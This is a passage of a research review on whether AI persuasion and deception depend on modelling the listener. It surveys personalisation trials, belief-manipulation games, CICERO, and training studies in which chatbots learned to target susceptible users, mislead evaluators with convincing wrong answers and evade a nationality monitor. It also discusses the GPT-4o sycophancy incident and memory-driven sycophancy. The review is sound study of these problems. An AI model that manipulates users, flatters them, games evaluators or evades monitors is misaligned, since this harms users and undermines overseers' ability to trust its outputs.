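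In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested whether information about the reader made GPT-4's messages more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues for 8,587 people, in some cases using the reader's demographic and political information. The tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than the untailored ones. Margetts told the University of Oxford (2024) that the study highlighted how persuasive GPT's "best message" on an issue was without targeting.

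In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three more ways to personalise conversations:

- They gave the model the person's initial rating and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on past conversations that included this information and nine further facts, such as age, education and party.
- They used the same information to help choose between possible replies.

Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, with a margin of error of 0.21 points, and no personalisation method added more than a point. For comparison, telling the model to focus on facts added 2.3 points.

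However, the 0.43 points measure only part of a user model's value, because models without the extra data could still learn about people from the conversation. The 2024 study avoids this problem because GPT-4 had no information about the reader when it wrote an untailored message.

More recent results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested messages asking for donations in two studies, and personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one. The paper's explanation is that the human writers in that study wrote for their own demographic group, while those in the other had to write for several. This could explain the difference for messages written by people, but not for those written by AI.

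Other recent work can't settle the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages. *Successive Training Stages* tailored its messages in the same way for every model it tested and gave the control group neutral texts, so it can compare models but can't show what tailoring contributed.

Researchers also need to measure what people do, not only what they think of the AI. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of an AI asking for donations. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they gave.

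### When it pays to know the person

Demographic data may be a poor guide to which message will work. In the earlier two-message example, if age and education let the system guess each person's group correctly 55% of the time, its success rate rises only from 50% to 52%. In the study by Park and colleagues, demographics also helped little in predicting survey answers.

Tailoring also fails if the same message is best for nearly everyone. That may be true of many political issues, if most people respond best to a long list of apparent facts.

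A further reason, which the example leaves out, is that a system in a conversation can send more than one message. Suppose it sends everyone both A and B, and each message works independently of the other. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88 in the first group and 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68 in the second. The average is 0.78, higher than the 0.7 for a system that knows everyone's group but sends each person only one message.

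An AI that can make 37 claims in a conversation may have little need to know which one will persuade the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one of several explanations for their results, since making more claims raises the chance that the listener hears the one she finds most convincing. If this is right, knowing the person should matter more for a short text message or advert. The 2024 study used single messages and still found no clear benefit from tailoring them, but it relied on demographic and political data, which may not have predicted well enough what each reader would find convincing.

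Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person can do worse than generic ones, as they did in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*. The same happens in the two-message example, where always sending the wrong message succeeds with probability (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3, compared with 0.5 for sending everyone the same message and 0.7 for perfect tailoring. An experiment that compared only correct and incorrect tailoring would therefore find a gain of 0.4, twice the gain over a generic message.

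Persuasion may still depend on a general model of people, and the 2025 study included a good example of one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This works much like a robot that plans one step ahead in an explicit world model, with the listener as its environment.

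The method added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. It made a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Giving the predictor personal data about the listener then added less than a point. Even without that data, the predictor was not entirely general, because it could see what the listener had written. Still, the result suggests a system can gain more from learning what persuades people in general than from additional facts about one person.

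### A game that requires a model of the target

In ordinary persuasion, an AI can succeed without knowing what the listener believes or wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces MindGames, a game in which it is very difficult to succeed without that knowledge. The game tests planning theory of mind as well as the ability to predict people.

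A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on how to regulate language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on the safety of the models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target is missing four. The target also has its own values and might like safety and speed.

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C makes the models less safe. But if it also reveals that B speeds up development and increases trust, the target will choose B, because it values both. Every game is designed so that the target rejects the persuader's proposal if it learns nothing or everything. To win reliably, the persuader has to know what the target values and which facts it is missing.

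It is also hard to win by luck. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two ruin the game and five make no difference. A persuader who picks a fact at random n times, possibly repeating itself, wins if both necessary facts come up and neither harmful one does. The probability of this is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the probability of avoiding the harmful facts, and the second is the probability that both necessary facts then appear. The result peaks at about 7.5% when n = 6.

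The game has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader sees what the target knows and values. In the hidden version, it has to ask or infer.

### From a rational bot to real opinions

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the game to compare people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The three experiments had different targets.

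The target in the first experiment was a bot that always chose the best proposal for its values, given what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second experiment, the targets were people who were assigned values to act on and received a bonus for choosing well. In the third, the targets were people who acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey.

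The table shows how often each persuader won. Each figure for the first experiment is based on about 200 games, and the numbers of games for the other two are in brackets.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
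| People with their own values | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |

Against the bot, o3 was excellent when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when these were hidden. The 124 human persuaders did about equally well in both versions. When the targets were people, however, o3 won far more often in the hidden version, and its success rate was higher than the human persuaders' in all four comparisons.

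o3's lead over people was statistically significant only in the revealed versions. The samples were also small, and the 94% comes from 17 wins in 18 games. Moore and colleagues discarded about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 60% in the third, because the target's first choice did not fit the assigned or estimated values. When they included the discarded games, o3's lead in the hidden version of the third experiment also became significant. So there is good evidence that o3 persuades people at least as well as ordinary human persuaders in this game, and weaker evidence that it outperforms them when it starts without knowing what the target thinks.

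o3 also played very differently from human persuaders. In the hidden version with assigned values, it asked 0.4 questions per game about what the target knew or wanted and revealed 4.4 facts, compared with 1.6 questions and 1.9 facts for humans.

### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after receiving the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden version of the second experiment, o3's messages would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games, but they persuaded the human targets in 51%. For human persuaders, the figures were 2% for the bot and 34% for people. So neither o3 nor the human persuaders won mainly by choosing the right facts.

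Part of the gap comes from how the bot and people handled ties. When two proposals were equally good for the target, the bot kept its original choice, but a person might agree to the persuader's proposal because it was no worse for them. In the second experiment, people made the same choice as the bot 61% of the time, an equally good choice 20% of the time and a better one 19% of the time. They almost never made a worse one, so o3 did not win by talking them into bad decisions.

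In the third experiment, people could also change their minds about what they valued. The examples Moore and colleagues published suggest that o3 succeeded partly by adding details that were not in the game. It told one person that a proposal for ocean turbines would increase local biodiversity by more than 20%, although the game specified only whether each proposal would help or harm the ocean. The bot ignored such details, but people could find them convincing.

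### What the game says about o3

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind but can persuade people without it. The second claim is well supported, since o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing and choosing facts that would rarely have persuaded the bot. The first claim depends on how we interpret o3's results against the bot.

In the revealed game, o3 used information about the target's beliefs and values to choose facts that would change the target's decision, and did this much better than people. This looks like at least part of a planning theory of mind, but Moore and colleagues argue that o3 could have matched facts to preferences without understanding how beliefs and desires cause a choice. The hidden game also tests whether a persuader can find out what the target thinks, and o3 failed it.

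But o3 may have failed for other reasons. It asked the bot 4.7 questions per game, not far below people's 6.1, but revealed 5.3 facts to their 2.5. Revealing one fact too many can lose the game, so a model that has learned to give long, informative answers could fail even if it understands its target. The bot is also an unusual partner, since people normally volunteer some of what they think. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of information could also explain the result.

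o3's failure was not a fluke, because the earlier model o1-preview had shown the same pattern in 2025. o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but did not do significantly better than chance in hidden ones. However, o3 is old by the standards of 2026, and newer models might do better, especially as o3 could already use information about the target and mainly needed to ask better questions and reveal less.

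### A better kind of personal data

Comparing the hidden and revealed games with human targets tests personalisation. Unlike the political trials, the revealed game gives the persuader exactly the information that determines which message should work. When targets were assigned values, o3's success rate rose from 51% in the hidden game to 66% in the revealed game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When targets used their own values, it rose from 43% to 94%, a statistically significant increase.

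That would be by far the largest benefit from knowing the person in any of these trials, but it depends on which games are counted. In Moore and colleagues' statistical model, seeing the target's knowledge and values multiplied o3's odds of winning by about 22. When they included the discarded games, the figure fell to 1.8 and was no longer significant. Human persuaders did not benefit significantly in either experiment. So the result is only weak evidence that relevant personal information could help an AI that is good at using it.

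The trials may also have been too short to show the value of a user model. In the political trials, the AI had about ten minutes with a stranger, and the most detailed profile contained a dozen or so items, far less than Park and colleagues learned from their two-hour interviews. A chatbot that someone has used every day for a year may have even more information than that. It can also pursue longer plans, such as gaining a person's trust before asking for anything. The theorems by Richens and colleagues suggest that longer plans require more knowledge of how people respond.

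### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive trial could adapt the three-group design suggested earlier for mood estimates. The same current AI model would try to persuade people in every group about issues they care about. It would get an accurate summary of each person's relevant beliefs and values in one group, another participant's summary in the second, and no summary in the third. If a general model of people is enough for persuasion, the accurate summaries should add little.

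The AI would still learn about everyone during the conversation. To measure how much this helps, researchers could give each member of a further group the messages the AI had written to someone else with the same initial opinion. These messages would contain just as many claims but would not respond to anything the reader said. They would sometimes read oddly, so the researchers would have to choose exchanges in which the AI's messages make sense on their own.

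One version of the trial should limit the AI to a few short messages. If AI persuades people mainly by making so many claims that one of them works, knowing the person should help much more under this limit. Repeating the conversations over several weeks would test whether the benefit grows as the AI learns more. The same model should also play the hidden game against the bot. If it won reliably there but accurate summaries did not make it more persuasive with real people, it would have a planning theory of mind that it did not need for persuasion.

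Judging by the margin of error in the 2025 study, such a trial would need several thousand conversations to detect a one-point difference between two versions.

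## Deception in games, tests and training experiments

MindGames rewards a persuader for choosing which true facts to reveal. Deception requires more, because the target has to end up believing something false. A system needs a model of other people's beliefs to plan a deception, but it can deceive without such a model if the deception is unplanned.

A poker player who bluffs expects her bet to convince her opponent that she has a good hand, so that he folds. She would not bluff if he had seen her cards. A deceiver has to represent the other person's mistaken belief because it is a step in the plan. Keller and Eisenmann note that Wimmer and Perner, who introduced the false-belief task, had already made this point.

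A system can also mislead people without representing anyone's beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably repeating what worked before. They call this conditioned deception, and class the poker player's bluff as tactical deception.

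A system that plans to deceive needs to make two predictions:

P(belief | message) and P(response | belief).

A system trained for approval needs to estimate only the probability that a given message will be approved. It may not compute even that, because training makes the messages that earned approval more frequent.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception in a way that covers both the dog and the poker player. Under its definition, a signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver responds reasonably to that belief, and the response benefits or could benefit the sender. The definition doesn't require intent, but applying it to an AI system still requires finding out what the system believes, which can be as hard as establishing intent.

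### Games and stories

In 2022 Meta introduced CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. CICERO explicitly modeled the human players, using the board and the conversations so far to predict each player's next moves. It planned its own moves based on those predictions and wrote messages to match the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

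Meta described CICERO as largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues disputed this description in 2023. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would help if anyone attacked there. CICERO revised its plan every turn, so some of the promises it broke may have matched its plan when it made them. That explanation fits the North Sea case poorly because CICERO had already made the agreement with Germany. Still, CICERO's model of human players predicted their moves rather than their beliefs, so the episode does not show that CICERO represented what England thought.

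Thilo Hagendorff tested language models on short stories in which deceiving someone is useful. In one, a burglar asks where an expensive item is. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to another room, while a version of the older GPT-3 failed even simple stories. Hagendorff (2024) found that GPT-4 deceived 99% of the time in simple stories and 71% of the time in stories where the target expects a lie. The harder stories are more informative, because a system that always names the wrong room would pass the simple ones.

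Language models have also played games with hidden roles. In Hoodwinked, a murder game, GPT-4 escaped more often as the killer than smaller models did. In Werewolf, a system that combined GPT-4 with a trained policy for choosing actions played the deceptive role and won as often as people did in that role. But a player can win such games because the others are careless. The rules also call for lying, so winning is weak evidence that a model would lie without being asked.

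### Producing beliefs through action

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can plan a series of actions to give characters particular beliefs without talking to them. A model could move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change an object's settings. The characters went wherever the model sent them and believed what they saw.

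Suppose the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is at reception. The model has to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception. Some goals involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Others combined two or three simpler goals that all had to hold at the end.

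Six models each attempted 600 tasks, of which 160 involved only true beliefs and 440 included a false one. Forty people attempted 15 tasks each, so one person attempted each task. The models also answered questions about stories in which the same goals had already been met. The table shows how often each succeeded, calculated from the paper's statistics.

| | Producing true beliefs | Producing false beliefs | Answering questions about the false beliefs |
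|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | no data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 succeeded at 82% of the tasks overall and people at 64%. Its whole advantage came from tasks that required producing a false belief. It did about as well at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them. In 74 of these 440 tasks, it achieved the goal but wrongly answered a question about a story with the same outcome. Question-only tests may therefore underestimate what a model can do when it acts.

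The comparison with people has limits. The participants were online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and they dragged pictures around a screen while the models worked in text. The researchers used pictures because people had done unexpectedly badly on a text version. People's results varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. GPT-5's success rate on false beliefs fell to roughly 60% when the researchers combined four or five goals.

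GPT-5 can clearly choose actions that will produce a given belief, as planning theory of mind requires. But these characters are much simpler than people. They never refuse to move, become suspicious or wonder why someone sent them out of the room. A model that keeps an accurate record of who saw what can succeed without knowing anything else about minds. It also doesn't have to find out what anyone thinks, which o3 failed to do in the hidden version of MindGames.

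### Difficulty or disposition

Every model, like the human participants, was better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, because it suggests that models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. How reassuring this is depends on why the gap exists. It should close as models improve if false beliefs are just harder to produce, but it could last if models are reluctant to produce them.

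Most of the evidence suggests that the gap reflects difficulty rather than reluctance to deceive. The simplest approach to any of these tasks is to put everything in its place while everyone watches, which often produces the right true beliefs but cannot produce false ones. The two Haiku models' results fit this approach. People had a gap of 35 percentage points, which is unlikely to come from guilt about misleading a cartoon character. GPT-5, the most capable model, had the smallest gap, at 8 points.

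Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions correctly in more than 80% of the false-belief tasks but produced the beliefs in less than half of them. This gap could reflect some reluctance to create false beliefs. Weak planning could also explain it, because a model can answer questions one at a time, while a goal requires several conditions to hold at once.

A better test would use true and false beliefs that take the same number of steps to produce, and would vary the reason for the deception. For example, hiding a birthday cake and hiding stolen money can require the same moves, so a model that did worse with the money would be showing reluctance rather than a lack of skill.

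Even then, the model would be following instructions, and Slater and colleagues point out that their results are not evidence about when a model would try to create a false belief without being told to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics separately from how well they work, in experiments with people in the US, the UK and India.

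### Manipulation learned from users' approval

Training experiments test whether deceptive behaviour can appear when nobody asks for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and those like the badly rated ones less likely.

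| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed, which the user could not see | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
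| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree even with extreme views |

The chatbot had already been through safety training and rarely behaved this way at first, except for agreeing with users' politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

This is not very surprising when every user rewards harm, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only a few such users. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

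Suppose the 2% of users approve only of harmful replies and the other 98% only of good ones. A chatbot that can't tell them apart gets 98% approval if it always gives good replies and 2% if it always gives harmful ones, so it has no incentive to do harm. If it can tell them apart, it can get 100% by targeting the 2% with harmful replies. Knowing the user therefore matters much more here than it did in the political persuasion trials.

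The chatbot may not need much of a user model to target susceptible users, since it could have just linked certain phrases to a certain kind of reply. Williams and colleagues compare this behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Targeting also emerged when the descriptions did not portray the susceptible users as gullible, so the chatbot can apparently use any clue that distinguishes them from other users.

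When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard safety tests for sycophancy and toxic language, presumably because those tests rarely contained the trigger. Adding ordinary safety training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores, so it could make a harmful chatbot look safer.

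The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter was less likely to catch this, and a user would be too.

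No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues call their advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. When they tried training the chatbot over conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a chatbot would learn to gain someone's trust over weeks to exploit it later.

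*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou, found a similar trade-off in newer small models trained to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training models for approval affects the people who evaluate them. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and a more general one based on users' preferences between chatbots' replies.

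Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups could earn more by judging correctly, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
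| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the specialised reward, evaluators were wrong about which of two answers was correct 59% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The trained question-answering model made fewer obvious mistakes in its arguments, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own checks. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58%, and its mistake was easy to find.

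The programming model could do this without representing an evaluator's mind. Evaluators in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues approximated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Training on this reward favours programs that work in simple cases, and people who check only simple cases will accept them.

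Time pressure probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes. Careful reviewers might be harder to mislead. The programming result is only just statistically significant when the researchers compare each evaluator's error rate before and after training. But the reward was clearly an important cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for output that was actually correct, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators much less often.

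No published study appears to have repeated either Williams's or Wen's experiment on a leading model of 2026. Outside researchers can't freely retrain most of those models, so the developers would probably have to run such a test.

### The human simulator

Wen's evaluators could have found the right answers with more time. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, considers cases where people cannot check the answer at all. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and has a world model that predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Its developers want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train another component, the reporter, to answer questions using the world model's internal state. They can train it only on cases where they think they know the answer.

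The reporter could learn to translate the world model's information about the diamond into an answer. It could instead become a human simulator, which answers with what it predicts a person watching the camera footage would believe. If the training footage is never misleading, both reporters give the same answers in training. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

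Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. Suppose the developers mislabel 3% of the cases because the footage misled them. A perfect translator will match 97% of their labels, while a perfect human simulator will match all of them. Adding harder cases does not solve the problem if people can't label those correctly either.

Here a better model of humans would make a system's answers less trustworthy. The human simulator also differs from the dog and the poker player because it represents what people believe but does not have to plan to change those beliefs.

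Wen's results fit this worry but do not confirm it. A human simulator has access to the truth but outputs something else, whereas a small model that writes a faulty program may have no information about the fault. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs with a probe. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than chance on Wen's model, possibly because that model contained no information about its own mistakes.

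Probes have worked better where a model was known to have the right answer. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best probe recovered 89% of the resulting loss in how well true answers could be separated from false ones, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The models had therefore kept much of the correct information while giving wrong answers. But the researchers had built in the errors on purpose, and probes might work less well on a human simulator that arises in ordinary training.

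### Beliefs and intentions in language models

Saying that a model lied implies that it believed one thing and said another. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often cannot establish what a model believes, let alone that it intended to mislead anyone.

Role-play can make deception tests hard to interpret. One honesty test casts the model as a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may have treated the scene as fiction, in which case the false assurance was a character's lie and not an attempt by the model to deceive anyone.

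A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The effect was much weaker when they told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini might record the first case as a lie, although the prompt may have misinformed the model.

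We can often guess what an animal wants and then infer what it believes from what it does. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, it probably doesn't believe there is food inside. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. In a pure conversation, the model also produces only text, so there are no separate actions to compare with its claims.

These problems hardly affect the results of Slater and colleagues, who gave the models their goals and defined what the characters believed. They matter much more for Hagendorff's stories and for games such as Werewolf, where deception is part of the fiction. Williams's main findings concern simulated users' approval, and Wen's concern real evaluators' mistakes. These are effects of the models' behavior, so the findings hold whatever the models believed, but they do not establish that either model planned to mislead anyone.

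Williams and colleagues looked for signs of planning by letting a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and often included plans to manipulate or deceive the user for that purpose. This is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its reply. The researchers had trained the chatbot only on replies, but its reasoning also changed to justify those replies.

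A simple learned response can look strategic. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants from other countries more critically. It may have planned this, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities.

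The difference between habitual and planned deception matters for safety because developers can often find a habit by testing the model's behaviour, then train it away. A system that plans to deceive could behave well whenever it recognises a test. Habits can also be hard to remove, though, as when the booking chatbot replaced its lies with discouragement.

The booking setting could also help show whether the chatbot's deception is a habit or a plan. Researchers could tell the trained chatbot that a particular user can see every error message. Falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded would no longer fool this user, so a chatbot that takes account of what the user knows should stop doing it. A chatbot that has only learned which replies earn approval will probably carry on. The test would work only if no such users had appeared in training, since otherwise the chatbot could have learned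 a separate habit for them.

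## Observations of deployed systems and incident reports

Language models played the users who taught Williams's chatbot to encourage harmful wishes, and Wen's evaluators spent only a few minutes on each answer. Deployed systems deal with real people, sometimes for months, and occasionally do things that nobody thought to test. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a newspaper account of a man who became convinced, during 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. Nobody in the trials described so far talked to a chatbot for that long.

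But such a case has no comparison group, so we don't know what the man would have come to believe without ChatGPT. Outsiders can rarely inspect the model either, so it is hard to tell why it answered as it did. A system that seems to understand people may only be copying a familiar tactic from its training data, or repeating responses that were rewarded in training.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

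OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights can be enough to tip the balance. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.8. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply wins when

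0.2w > 0.1(1 − w),

which means when w is more than a third. At a weight of 30% training still favours honesty, and at 35% it favours flattery. This could explain how several changes that each looked harmless caused a problem in combination.

OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good before the launch. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and went ahead because users liked the new version. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured success partly by the same kind of user approval that had helped cause it.

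Nothing in this account requires a user model. A chatbot can agree with someone just by reading her message, and if most users reward agreement, it can do well by treating them all the same way. User modelling would be better supported if ChatGPT had flattered people who like flattery and been blunt with everyone else, much as Williams's chatbot singled out susceptible users. OpenAI published no data on whether ChatGPT did this. It also called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that trained the same model with and without the new reward signal.

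### Chatbots that remember their users

The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

Jain and colleagues built a simple memory themselves and found that it had large effects on sycophancy in some models. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, asking 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts that any of the students might have had. Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, so the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that this person was at least partly at fault. They compared replies written without context with replies based on either a student's conversations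 or a memory profile that a language model had extracted from them.

| | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

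A profile contains less information than the conversations it comes from, yet it increased agreement much more in three of the five models. Knowing more about the student is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Jain and colleagues suggest that the prompt's instruction to personalise the reply may matter more. In three models, agreement also rose by 5 to 15 points when the researchers added unrelated conversations with nothing about the student.

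Political questions gave a different result. Two of the models explained possible government policies, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving a model a student's conversations made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But ratings were higher when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, by a quarter to half a point when the inference was very accurate. This suggests that the models used what they had inferred, although they may sometimes have repeated views that a student had stated outright. The sample was small, and the researchers could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots.

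Memory can also make a chatbot agree with users more by recording the wrong things. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems, which store short notes on a conversation and give them to the chatbot later. Suppose a user says that antibiotics will cure her flu, and the chatbot explains that they don't work against viruses. If the notes record only what the user said, the next conversation starts without the correction.

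In this study, simulated users expressed a mistaken belief, and the researchers later asked a question to which that belief suggested the wrong answer. When GPT-5.2 had the whole earlier conversation, it switched to the user's wrong answer on 5.7% of the moral questions it had answered correctly without any context. When it had notes from a memory system instead, it switched on 18% to 41% of them, depending on the system. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where the rate rose from about 1% to at most 4%.

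With one memory system, the rate was almost the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's moral error (44%) or argued against it (42%). It fell to 7% if the user then accepted the correction. When the user had been right, accurate notes corrected 72% to 87% of the wrong answers on moral questions. The models followed their notes whether the notes were right or wrong, which doesn't require understanding the user.

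*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models for sycophancy caused by stored memories. The researchers deliberately searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure does not show how often memory distorts ordinary answers.

These studies measured what the models wrote, not how it affected people. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot that gave relationship advice. One version received summaries of earlier sessions, another a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third no personal information. The results cover the 992 people who completed all five daily sessions.

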